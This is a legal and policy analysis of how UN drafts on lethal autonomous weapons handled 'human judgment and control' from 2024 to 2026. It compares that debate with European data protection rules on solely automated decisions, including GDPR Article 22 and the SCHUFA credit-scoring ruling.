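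On May 12, 2025, in den Bosch reversed the nouns to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". He told UN delegates that for most of them the necessary level of control was "very much context dependent" (in den Bosch, in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). In both his versions, "human" applies to judgment and control alike. The wording in the July 2024 draft was "appropriate control and human judgment", so software that keeps a drone inside a boundary might have counted as the control. The same ambiguity returned in September 2026.

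Human Rights Watch (2025) objected to making control depend on the context. In its view, the available level of human judgment and control should determine whether a context is suitable for the weapon, "not the other way around". Supporters of cluster munitions had often argued that these weapons were safe to use against tanks in a desert, but armed forces then used them repeatedly in cities and towns. A binding limit on where a weapon may operate would offer more protection than that argument did, but "context-appropriate" doesn't set such a limit by itself, and it doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate.

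### Four drafts compared

Delegates discussed the phrase as part of the rolling text, in den Bosch's "best guess" at a set of elements for a future instrument. The table compares four versions. The full July wording is in GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary* (2024), and the December wording is in its *Rolling text* (2025). The November column follows Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025) and Digital Watch, and the May column mainly follows in den Bosch's briefing.

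| Point | July 2024 | November 2024 | May 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of control | Prohibited | Prohibited, with a separate duty to ensure control | Briefing mentions no ban | No explicit ban; control "is needed" and states "should ensure" it |
| Nominal human input | Weapons that need only nominal input count as LAWS | Not in the definition quoted by Article 36 | Briefing doubts that unpacking a weapon counts as intervention | Not mentioned |
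| Listed measures | "Must" limit targets, time, area, scale and number of engagements; deactivation or self-destruction | Limits on targets, time, area and scale; use only against objects that are military by nature | Limits on targets, time, area, scale and number of engagements; self-destruction or self-deactivation | "Should" limit targets, time, area and number of engagements; deactivation or self-destruction; "military objects" only |
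| Predictability and explainability | Effects "must be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" | All four qualities included | Probably all four | Effects "adequately anticipated and controlled" |

The ban on weapons without control became stronger before it was removed. In July 2024 it covered LAWS operating "without appropriate control or human judgement". A government could read "or" to mean that a weapon was illegal only if it lacked both, and "control" did not have to be human. The November version prohibited LAWS without context-appropriate human control and judgment, so a weapon would need both. It is unclear from In den Bosch's briefing whether the ban was still in the May draft, but it was gone by December.

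A defender of the December text could still derive a ban from its other paragraphs. One prohibits LAWS that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, and another makes context-appropriate human judgment and control necessary to ensure compliance. If a weapon's design rules out such control, nobody can ensure that its use is lawful, so the weapon should be illegal.

The argument is reasonable, but a government could still claim that in tests its weapon hit only lawful targets, and that a weapon can comply with the law even if no human ensures it. An explicit ban would rule out this reply, and Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for one because the text "does not make clear that a lack of such control warrants a prohibition".

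In December the chair also moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to LAWS (Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). Australia had argued in March that context-appropriate control was not an existing IHL norm, and the move is a partial concession to this argument. The move would matter little if the draft became a treaty, because a treaty could create the duty directly. If the document is non-binding, however, the move makes it harder to argue that states already have the duty.

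Delegations disagreed over nominal human input in August 2024. The July draft treated a weapon as autonomous if it needed only nominal input after activation. Suppose a weapon finds a target and waits for an operator to press "confirm", and the operator presses it every time without seeing why the weapon chose the target. Under the July wording, this weapon would be a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) and subject to the rules for LAWS. Without that wording, its manufacturer could argue that the button press is human intervention and that the weapon is outside the definition.

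Some delegations said that "nominal human input" was open to different interpretations and could go elsewhere in the text. The chair dropped it from the definition by the end of the week. Panama protested that most delegations present had supported the phrase, according to Varella (2024), in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*. In den Bosch returned to the problem in May 2025, asking whether taking a device out of its box counted as human intervention. He answered "Probably not" but left open what would count.

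The December draft has no rule for the "confirm" button. Its recommendation that states mitigate automation bias might help an operator who trusts the screen too much, but it applies only to weapons that already meet the definition. Even the July wording covered only weapon systems, so it would probably not have applied to software that recommends targets for piloted aircraft. SIPRI also notes that the rolling text's definition is narrower than the range of military AI that worries some participants, which includes software that supports targeting decisions.

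Under the July text, states "must" limit targets, time, area and the number of engagements. The December text keeps most of the July measures, but states only "should" ensure control through measures that include these limits. None of the four versions gives a figure for any of the limits, and both the July and December texts accept a self-destruct mechanism in place of a way for someone to switch the weapon off. A commander could therefore launch a munition that destroys itself after an hour but that nobody can recall before then.

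Some details also became less strict. In July a weapon was not to modify its mission parameters without "appropriate control and human judgement", while in December it should not "significantly" modify them without human intervention. The November draft restricted some uses to objects that are military objectives by nature, but the December text used the less exact term "military objects". Under IHL a school is not a military objective by nature, but it can become one if soldiers fire from it. The December wording doesn't make clear whether such a school counts as a military object.

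The December draft also added a call for a human to assess the legal obligations, especially regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. It added "due regard for ethical considerations" after many delegations had complained in August 2024 that ethics was missing. The earlier draft's general duty to ensure control across the weapon's life cycle spelled out neither.

The argument over predictability was partly about what a legal text should contain. The United States argued that the four qualities lacked consensus, were not required by existing IHL and did not belong in a legal instrument. Russia wanted to delete the paragraph because it did not consider the qualities legal categories. Both governments preferred language the group had already agreed. Pakistan replied that delegates would not have needed a three-year mandate just to readopt their old conclusions.

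The United States is right that existing treaties do not use these terms, but users need some of these qualities to meet duties in those treaties. Article 36 argued in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) that a weapon must have them for its users to anticipate and control the effects of an attack. The December draft kept that aim but dropped the list of qualities.

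Suppose a munition searches for hot engines and hits a tractor. Its user may have foreseen some risk to farm vehicles and kept the search area small, which could satisfy the December wording. But the July draft required effects to be traceable and explainable, and these would be neither if nobody could reconstruct why the munition hit the tractor. Investigators would then find it hard to tell whether the munition was defective or the commander was careless. The July 2026 draft restored the four qualities in their changed form.

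### Agreement under a neutral name, or a gradual loss

Supporters of the process think delegations agreed on much of the substance once they stopped arguing over "meaningful". *Working paper* (Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, 2025), submitted in November 2025 for 42 parties to the CCW, noted "growing convergence" around context-appropriate human judgment and control. Its signatories considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. Spoljaric (2025), the ICRC's president, had said in May that the draft was becoming "a sound basis for negotiations".

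Some of the strongest supporters of meaningful human control accepted the neutral name too. Stop Killer Robots told delegates in March 2025 that "context-appropriate" might have the same substance as "meaningful", but warned that it could have a more specific meaning in national policies. Sierra Leone, which had co-sponsored a draft treaty on autonomous weapons, saw "significant convergence" between that treaty and the rolling text, including on the need for human control, according to a United Nations transcript. The limits on targets, time and area remained in the drafts for more than a year.

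Critics see a series of concessions to a small group of militarily powerful states. Varella wrote that each of the four definitions discussed in August 2024 was "significantly weaker than the previous one". Before that session, Article 36 had predicted that delegations would weaken the text. By December 2025 the text no longer included the ban on LAWS without human control, used "should" instead of "must" for the main limits, and omitted "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" from its requirements for a weapon's effects.

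The comparison supports the critics' view that the text lost force, though not steadily, since the November 2024 draft was firmer about human control than July's. No state lost an existing duty, because none of these drafts was in force. There was also real convergence on the limits, but the 42 parties that signed are only about a third of the 128. They include France, Germany and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel or the United Kingdom.

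The 42 governments' paper, dated November 26, 2025, predates the revised draft of December 18, so it cannot count as approval of the draft's wording. According to Acheson, most observers still welcomed the draft as a good basis for negotiations when the chair presented it to them in January, but some wanted the language on predictability restored. One delegation wanted a ban on systems that allow neither meaningful nor context-appropriate human control.

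## The 2026 dispute over "control and human judgment"

When the GGE met in Geneva on March 2, 2026, the rolling text still called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The report it adopted six months later calls for "control and human judgment", which reverses the two nouns and puts "human" before "judgment" only. Delegates spent much of their final week on that change and on the sentence meant to explain it.

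The chair, Robert in den Bosch, listed his revisions to the text when the last session opened, according to a United Nations transcript. He issued a revised rolling text on June 5 and placed it in a draft final report on July 7, so the June and July drafts contain the same elements. In both, he asked for "human judgement and control" and made clear that this need not mean constant direct control. On August 11 he circulated "additional suggestions", in which he reversed the order of "judgement" and "control" and gave context its own paragraph, with factors for users to consider, such as the operational setting and what the weapon can do.

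In den Bosch told delegates that the suggestions did not revise the draft report and were only meant to help them find common ground. But he proposed that the session start from the suggestions, because the group had only 30 hours of meeting time left. Governments that preferred the July wording therefore had to argue for restoring it.

The UN's transcripts of these meetings come from speech-recognition software. It once transcribed "control and human judgment" as "controlling human judgment", so individual words in the quotations may be wrong.

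### Why some governments wanted the new order

The United States and South Korea had asked for this order in 2025. Israel gave the clearest reason for it in the main debate. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that "human judgment and control", presented as a single concept, might suggest "a form of ongoing human control over the operation of the system". Israel accepted that other readings were possible. In its view, people can exercise judgment when they design a weapon, set its limits, plan the mission and switch it on, without supervising every stage.

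The July draft had already addressed this reading by stating that control need not be constant or direct. Changing the word order addressed the same complaint but, unlike that statement, left open who or what exercises control.

Portugal had said that control must be inherently human. The British delegate replied that human mechanisms are "only one facet of the broader set of controls" that lawful use may require. Other controls are built into how armed forces govern their people and equipment over a weapon's life. In the British view, the judgment that applies the law must stay human. The delegate pointed to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to weigh expected harm against the anticipated military advantage. Measures of control then put that judgment into effect.

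This argument has some merit. A programmed boundary that stops a drone from leaving a valley is a control in the ordinary sense of the word, and it works even while the operator is asleep. But Pakistan based its reply on the fact that a person sets the boundary. Its delegate said that people limit the area and the duration, set the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off, and that "there is no other actor who would do these things". A text that applies "human" to judgment but not to control invites the reading that "a machine could control itself".

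The worry was more than grammatical, because in the same debate Finland's delegate used "control" for something that software does by itself. The delegate said that every weapon has a point of no return, after which people can no longer abort the attack, but that with LAWS "onboard intelligence and self-control of the system can abort the attack". Finland was arguing about a different clause and was not proposing a definition of control.

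Norway gave three reasons for keeping "human" with "control": people should keep a central role in the use of force, they must interpret the law and apply it to the facts, and they must be able to impose the result on the weapon so that its effects stay in line with what the chain of command intended. "Human judgment" covers the second reason well enough, but the third is about control. Sri Lanka added that liability for war crimes depends on a person's intent and knowledge, which are hard to establish if control becomes a technical matter.

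Belgium considered the old phrase itself a retreat from "meaningful human control" and held that control could not become a "merely technical, procedural, or systemic function". In its September 1 statement to delegates, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch said that many of the chair's suggestions only fine-tuned the language, but it strongly recommended linking "human" to both "control" and "judgment".

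Few opponents of the new word order treated it as a reason to block the text, but several made their acceptance depend on the next sentence, so the dispute moved there. Greece preferred the old wording but could accept the new one because that sentence made clear that humans exercise the control. Canada and Bulgaria set the same condition. Norway would also accept it if the whole package kept "the essence of what we mean by human control".

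### Control over the weapon or over its effects

In the chair's version, human beings "exercise such control directly or indirectly, provided they determine" that the use of the weapon will be lawful, based on the attack's anticipated effects. Most delegations could accept that control may be direct or indirect. The ICRC, which has often pressed for stricter rules, said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not always require "direct human control over a weapon system itself". The ICRC did not regard this as a new rule, because users are already expected under existing law to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do.

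That is a sensible place to put the requirement. An artillery crew has no control over a shell in flight, but can control its effects by choosing where and when to fire. The effects of a weapon that picks its own target an hour after launch are much harder to control, because they depend on what enters the area in the meantime.

Ireland proposed replacing the sentence with text stating that constant direct control is not required and that people may control the weapon directly or indirectly. With either form of control, the text would require them to make the necessary legal judgment and keep the capacity to give effect to it "throughout the operation of the system".

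Singapore objected to those last words because they seemed to require constant human control, which would "contradict the very notion of autonomy" and be impossible to apply in air defense. Its delegate said that when threats arrive within seconds, no human is likely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully. An officer on a ship under missile attack may indeed have five seconds or less to act. Finland shared the concern and suggested deleting the end of Ireland's sentence.

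Norway answered that the sentence does not mean continuous control. In its view, somebody must be able to intervene only when the law requires a new judgment, so that they can apply the result to the weapon at that moment. Norway also proposed an amended text, under which people must keep this capacity "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

This is a good answer for Singapore's example. An officer who switches on a ship's defenses on the open sea makes the main judgment then, and is not legally required to do the impossible in the next five seconds. The answer is less useful to governments that want long-range weapons that search for targets, because the facts can change a great deal over an hour and attackers have a continuing duty to take care to spare civilians. Under Norway's wording, a munition that nobody can recall would be hard to justify anywhere with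 traffic. Singapore had picked the case in which Ireland's clause looks least reasonable, and limiting the clause for weapons with only seconds to act would have addressed that case.

### "Provided they determine"

Pakistan's second objection was to the word "provided". Its delegate said this might only be a matter of grammar, but one "with large consequences". The clause made control conditional on a determination, so a government could claim it had met the requirement once somebody had made that determination. The determination "could become a substitute for the control rather than the reason for it". A state could decide in good faith beforehand that using a system would be lawful, and would then have met its duty even if it could not restrain the system afterwards.

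Norway also read the clause as suggesting that a decision before activation is enough, which its delegate said is sometimes true, but not always. New Zealand worried that compliance would end once the determination was made, and the ICRC agreed that people also have to act on it.

Israel objected to the same clause for the opposite reason. It thought the words might require a human determination for each use, which in its view IHL does not demand and which is hard to reconcile with indirect control. Its alternative kept "directly or indirectly" but asked only that the use of LAWS "will comply with applicable IHL", without requiring any particular person to determine this.

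A hypothetical case shows how much the versions differ. A commander studies a 20-by-20-kilometer area and concludes that only military vehicles are driving there. The commander then launches a munition that searches the area for an hour and cannot be recalled. Half an hour after the launch, a line of tractors carrying families enters the area.

| Version | What people must do | Is the requirement met? |
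|---|---|---|
| Chair, August | Determine from the anticipated effects that the use will be lawful | Yes, on the reading Pakistan feared, if the commander decided in good faith |
| Ireland | Judge, and keep the capacity to act on the judgment throughout | No, because nobody can act once the munition is in the air |
| Norway's amendment | Judge, and be able to act whenever the law requires a new judgment | No, once the tractors make a new judgment necessary |
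| Israel | No particular step; the use must comply with IHL | It depends on whether the resulting strike is lawful |

The chair's clause is a little stronger than the table suggests. "Anticipated effects" have to include what a reasonable commander would expect to happen during the hour, so if families use that road every morning, the determination was flawed from the start. Ukraine supported the clause for this reason. Its delegate noted that control and judgment were still "not entirely defined" and wanted criteria that could be tied to the reasonable military commander, a standard courts already know. The clause fails when the change was not foreseeable and nobody can respond to it.

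The United States tried to compromise with Ireland. According to Pakistan's delegate, it had suggested that morning that people should give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon. Pakistan welcomed the suggestion but suspected that it would require only care and diligence. "Care is a standard of conduct," the delegate said, whereas capacity "is an ability to act". For example, a commander may take care when launching a munition that cannot be recalled, but has no ability to act on it afterward.

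Most of these versions did not specify who the "human beings" are. The Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, speaking also for Utrecht University, proposed using the existing legal phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and requiring those people to be able to anticipate how the weapon would behave. This would have put the duty on identifiable officers and prevented an engineer's judgment years earlier from satisfying it.

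### The list of measures

A list of practical measures followed the general sentences: a responsible chain of command, a human assessment of the legal obligations, limits on the weapon's operation, a ban on the weapon changing its own mission, and a way to deactivate it. Governments disagreed about whether these measures were requirements or examples.

The ICRC considered the measures already a bare minimum, because none of them sets a maximum area or duration and several require only that a user *can* do something. Israel called them "practical tools" and wanted the opening words to read "can include, where appropriate". Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Australia said it could not support wording that required them in all circumstances.

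In den Bosch's solution was an opening line that made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Norway's delegate called this "quite clever." Pakistan would have preferred an obligation but accepted the ambiguity, saying, "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either." The wording kept all sides in the talks, and it allows two governments to adopt the same list while one treats it as binding practice and the other as a set of options to choose from.

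States' positions on the list did not match their positions on the phrase. China wanted "human control" at the core of the text and supported returning to the old order, but it would have kept only the limit on types of targets and dropped those on scale, duration and area. The United States, which had long preferred "control" without "human", found "can" too weak because under IHL people must actually limit a weapon's effects where the rules require it. It listed three measures as always necessary: a chain of command, an assessment of the expected harm to civilians, and steps to limit that harm. It also proposed a new measure, to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", but only "to the extent feasible". It wanted looser wording on deactivation than the chair's, with no requirement that deactivation be timely.

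The phrases that China and the United States favored were a poor guide to their positions, and Russia is a similar case. A week after the session, its delegate called human control "an important element" of compliance with international humanitarian law, but added that the forms and methods of control "should be left up to states to decide".

Two details of the list drew objections. The chair's version barred substantial changes to the mission unless a human executed or authorized them. Belgium pointed out that this could be any human, even an employee of the manufacturer approving a change that the weapon had proposed. It asked for "a human operating the system" instead. The July draft had also listed the number of engagements among the limits, but the August suggestions left it out as already covered by "scale". Norway, Nigeria, Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked to restore it,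 while Denmark welcomed its removal. Norway argued that if a weapon may attack three times before somebody has to authorize it again, its results stay close to what that person intended.

### The last two days

On the morning of September 3, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft report and explained it paragraph by paragraph, according to a United Nations transcript. The biggest cut was a paragraph on manufacturing and other issues. The ICRC had counted it among the draft's prohibitions. In den Bosch said that some delegations could not accept "shall" in the paragraph because the word implies a treaty, while "should" risked "watering down existing obligations". He could not find a verb that worked, so he removed the paragraph and left the subject to future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. Armenia regretted that the draft did not mention transfers or the risk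 of weapons ending up in the wrong hands.

Several delegations then warned that they could make no further concessions. Belgium's delegate said, "The only way to build from here is up." Switzerland called the draft "a minimum substantive basis," and Brazil said any further dilution would be untenable.

The text was cut further before it was adopted. The Thursday draft apparently still contained the terms "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable", since in den Bosch said he had clarified concepts in that paragraph which some delegations did not accept as legal terms. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the adopted report does not contain these terms and also lost the references to design and development and to ethical considerations. The organization says Russia and the United States were among those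 who insisted on the changes. Austria later complained of fundamental changes "brought to the table by a few delegations at last minute".

The group adopted the report by consensus. The official date is September 4, but delegates finished in the early hours of Saturday, after in den Bosch proposed on Friday evening to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that keeps the date from changing. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced it. UNODA (2026) now lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

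In den Bosch presented the resulting report the following week at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report contains a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. His summary doesn't show which version of the disputed second sentence prevailed.

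| Passage | July draft | When it changed | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core phrase | "Human judgement and control" | August 11 | "Control and human judgment" |
| Number of engagements | Among the limits | August 11 | Probably absent |
| Only military objectives by nature | Already gone | Before July | Probably absent |
| Manufacture and related issues | A separate paragraph | September 3 | Absent |
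| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Required of the weapon's operation and functioning | After September 3 | Absent; people must be able to understand the use and anticipated effects |
| Ethical considerations | Part of the human assessment | By the time of adoption | Absent |
| Changes to the mission | Need a human | Reworded in August and on September 3 | Kept |

Two entries are marked "probably absent" because in den Bosch remarked that the Thursday version of the limits essentially followed the group's 2023 report. That report covered types of targets, duration, area and scale, but not the number of engagements or objectives that are military by nature.

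The second of these omissions matters more. The ICRC's working paper for the session gave the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a time and then return to its owner. While it carries troops, the bus may be a military objective by use. A weapon programmed to hunt for it could strike after it has gone back to carrying passengers. A tank or a military radar does not change its status in this way, so limiting weapons to such targets removes much of the danger without anyone having to watch them. The July draft also lacked a ban on targeting people, which the ICRC wanted partly to protect wounded or surrendering soldiers.

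The replacement for the four lost qualities is weaker but still has some use. If people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, a commander has some basis for judging an attack. However, the summary by in den Bosch doesn't specify who must understand them. An engineer at the factory might understand them while the officer who launches the weapon does not. The word "traceable" also related to the investigation after a strike, whereas anticipated effects concern only what comes before it.

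Accounts differ on how far the report narrowed the applicable law. Human Rights Watch says it went from all international law to IHL alone. The phrase In den Bosch used, "international law applicable in armed conflict", comes from the CCW's preamble and is wider than IHL. Norway thought it would include human rights law as far as that applies in war. Under either reading, the ICRC's concern about police forces acquiring these weapons falls largely outside the text.

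The report became more exact about which weapons count as LAWS. Its definition excludes some weapons for which people have picked a "specific group of targets". Before adoption, in den Bosch recorded the understanding that this phrase means a particular formation, not a whole category of targets. The Pentagon's directive has made much the same distinction since 2023.

Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" but still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. According to a summary of an article published by the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, the report does little more than restate existing IHL. Belgium had wanted to avoid that result, but it is the correct one for Australia, which sees control and human judgment as a means of complying with the law and not as a separate duty.

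### What Türkiye put on record

Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate read out a statement and asked for it to appear in the record. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the report creates no obligations and that its references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" or require constant direct control. Türkiye also said that accepting the text did not mean admitting that the rules are customary law, which would bind it without a treaty.

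Türkiye also interpreted the passage on changes to the mission as still allowing a weapon to act autonomously within parameters that a person authorized earlier, including to navigate and to protect itself. "Self-protection" could include a drone firing at a missile launcher as well as dodging the missile. Türkiye added that the report does not oblige anyone to share source code or training data, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

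In den Bosch promised to record the statement. That does not make it the group's interpretation, but it allows Türkiye to deny later that it agreed to more. Norway and Pakistan had also explained during the debate how they understood the words, so the next negotiators will start with an agreed phrase and incompatible readings of it.

### The First Committee and the Review Conference

In March, in den Bosch had told delegates that he did not envisage recommendations in the report and would leave the way forward to the Review Conference. But in the final version, the group recommended that the conference endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and that it decide by consensus how the work should continue. Human Rights Watch reported that by then 76 states supported moving to negotiations on a binding treaty, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, which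 was a majority but not enough under the consensus rule.

A majority is enough to pass a resolution in the UN General Assembly. In October, 163 states supported a new resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The Assembly's previous resolution had called on CCW parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". Such votes show how isolated the opponents are, but they cannot give the GGE a mandate.

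Only the CCW's parties could do that, and they met in Geneva from November 16. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not solve any of the outstanding issues. Austria and six other states (Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) now sought a binding protocol. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. This was a looser test than the one used for September's count of 76. The United States favored voluntary norms, according to Jurist, and Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was sufficient. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the softer result mainly to Russia.

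Early on Saturday, November 21, the parties agreed that the GGE should elaborate an international instrument on LAWS in 2027 and 2028. They did not decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the group is to recommend one when it finishes its work. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the agreement a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

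The wording gives the Swiss description some support, since the old mandate was for "elements of an instrument" and the new one is for the instrument itself. But the drafters will have to write it without knowing what kind of instrument it will be. In den Bosch deleted a paragraph in September because "shall" sounded like a treaty and "should" would have weakened duties that already exist. The group will face the same choice between "shall" and "should" in 2027, in every paragraph that tells a state to do something.

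## Solely automated decisions and meaningful human involvement

Civilian law had binding rules on computer decisions decades before the UN talks on weapons began. In December 1977, French legislators adopted a rule that restricted what an organization may do based on a computer's output alone. It did not describe the control people must have. European data protection law still takes this approach to decisions about individuals, such as those on loans, jobs and benefits.

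### From the French law to the GDPR

Article 2 of the French law, as set out in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), bars courts from basing any decision that assesses human behavior on a computer-generated profile of the person. Administrative and private decisions of this kind may use such a profile, but not as their sole basis. A bank manager, for example, could consider a profile alongside other evidence. Article 3 gives people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind computer results used against them.

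The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, which told member states what their own laws had to achieve, kept the word "solely" and dropped the separate rule for courts. Article 15, as reproduced by Better Regulation, gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely on automated processing" of data meant to evaluate things such as their performance at work or creditworthiness. A company could still automate decisions about contracts if it granted the person's request or had safeguards, such as letting the person put their point of view.

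Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organization may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least obtain "human intervention", express a view and contest the result. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records.

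The legal effect of human involvement depends on when it happens. If a person takes part before the decision is made, Article 22 may not apply to it. "Human intervention" comes after the software has decided, and only if the applicant asks for it.

### How one click could defeat the rule

*Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, the older short guide from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, defines an automated decision as one made "without any human involvement". This can be read to mean that any human step stops a decision from being "solely" automated. A bank whose software refuses loans could then hire a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal, and it would no longer need a contract, a law or consent to justify the decision. The customer would also lose the right to ask for human intervention, and so would have fewer rights than someone whom the software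 refused directly.

In Article 22, "based solely on" can also describe the grounds for a decision, whoever issues it. On this reading, if the clerk looks only at the score, the refusal still rests solely on automated processing. The French phrase "sole basis" supports this reading even more clearly.

The EU's data protection authorities took much the same view before the GDPR applied, in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). They said human involvement must be meaningful, not just a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The civilian regulators kept this rule against nominal human input, while the UN drafters dropped a similar clause.

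The guidelines do not specify how a regulator can tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. The Dutch authority tried to be more specific in a March 2025 draft. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, it argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when warranted.

### A credit score as a decision

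Companies could also avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, computes scores that predict whether people will repay their debts and supplies them to lenders. A lender turned down a woman, identified in court only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose her data and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

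The EU Court of Justice rejected that defense in December 2023, in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The judges worked through three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring clearly did.
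- The effect must be legal or similarly significant. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

Where a score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, producing it is therefore an automated decision in its own right.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. After the judgment, as Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the duties under Article 22 fall on the agency as well as the lender. The Court also called the article a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

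According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court deciding OQ's case still had to establish whether the score had determined the refusal, whether an exception covered the scoring, and whether SCHUFA met the other requirements.

The judgment's test differs from the token-gesture test. Suppose 300 applicants score too low and the bank's staff refuse 297 of them. If the staff read every file with care and agreed with the score because it was accurate, their involvement was no token gesture. But a low score still led to refusal in almost all cases, so the score might count as determining, although the Court set no percentage for this.

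The Court's argument about circumvention also depends on three parties being involved: an agency, a lender and an applicant. A bank that computes its own scores cannot say another company is responsible, so such cases depend mostly on the token-gesture test. Even so, the Court went much further than the Pentagon's directive, which does not cover software that recommends targets.

### One loan refusal under each rule

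Maria, a hypothetical applicant, asks a bank for a €10,000 loan. An outside agency gives her a credit score of 35 out of 100, and the bank wants at least 40. The bank could refuse her in three ways. Its website could refuse her within a second. A clerk who sees only the score and always refuses applicants below 40 could click "refuse". Or a loan officer who has approved one in four of the other applicants with low scores could read her pay slips and bank statements and decide against her.

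| Rule | Website refuses | Clerk clicks | Officer studies the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| French law, 1978 | Unlawful, if the score counts as a profile of her behavior | Also unlawful, as the score is the only basis | Lawful |
| 1995 Directive | Lawful if she can put her point of view | Depends on the reading of "solely" | Outside the rule |
| GDPR, if any human step counts | Needs a contract, law or consent | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |
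| GDPR with the token-gesture test | Needs a contract, law or consent | Needs a contract, law or consent | Outside the rule |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | The agency's scoring needs an exception too | The agency's scoring needs an exception too | Probably outside, as the score is not decisive |
| UK law since February 2026 | Lawful with safeguards | Lawful with the same safeguards | Outside the rule |

These rules affect whether the bank needs a special justification for refusing Maria by computer, and whether she can make someone review her case. They don't entitle her to the loan. The token-gesture test matters most in the clerk's case, because without it the clerk's click would deprive her of both protections.

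The French rule is the strictest for the website's refusal because Article 2 has no exception for contracts or consent, but it covers only judgments of behavior that rest on a profile. The GDPR covers more kinds of decision but gives the bank ways to justify them. An online lender can ask for explicit consent on the application form, so Article 22 may restrict automated lending less in practice than the word "prohibition" suggests.

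### Britain's new definition and looser rule

The UK kept its own copy of the GDPR after Brexit. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in that copy with four new articles, which have been fully in force since February 5, 2026. They don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

Article 22A puts the regulators' test into law. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person. The SCHUFA judgment addressed a similar concern, but it does not bind British courts because it came after Brexit.

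The Act also "largely removed" the broad prohibition that this definition used to trigger, according to Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*. A British bank can now use software alone to refuse loans without showing that this is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or covered by explicit consent. It still needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data. It must also tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and give them access to human intervention. The prohibition survives mainly for decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

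Parliament left "meaningful" undefined, but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that a certain kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to decide whether a clerk who always clicks "refuse" is meaningfully involved.

The intelligence services have an easier test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have stepped in, even if the officer never looked at it. This is roughly the human-on-the-loop standard, while banks and employers need somebody who actually takes part in the decision.

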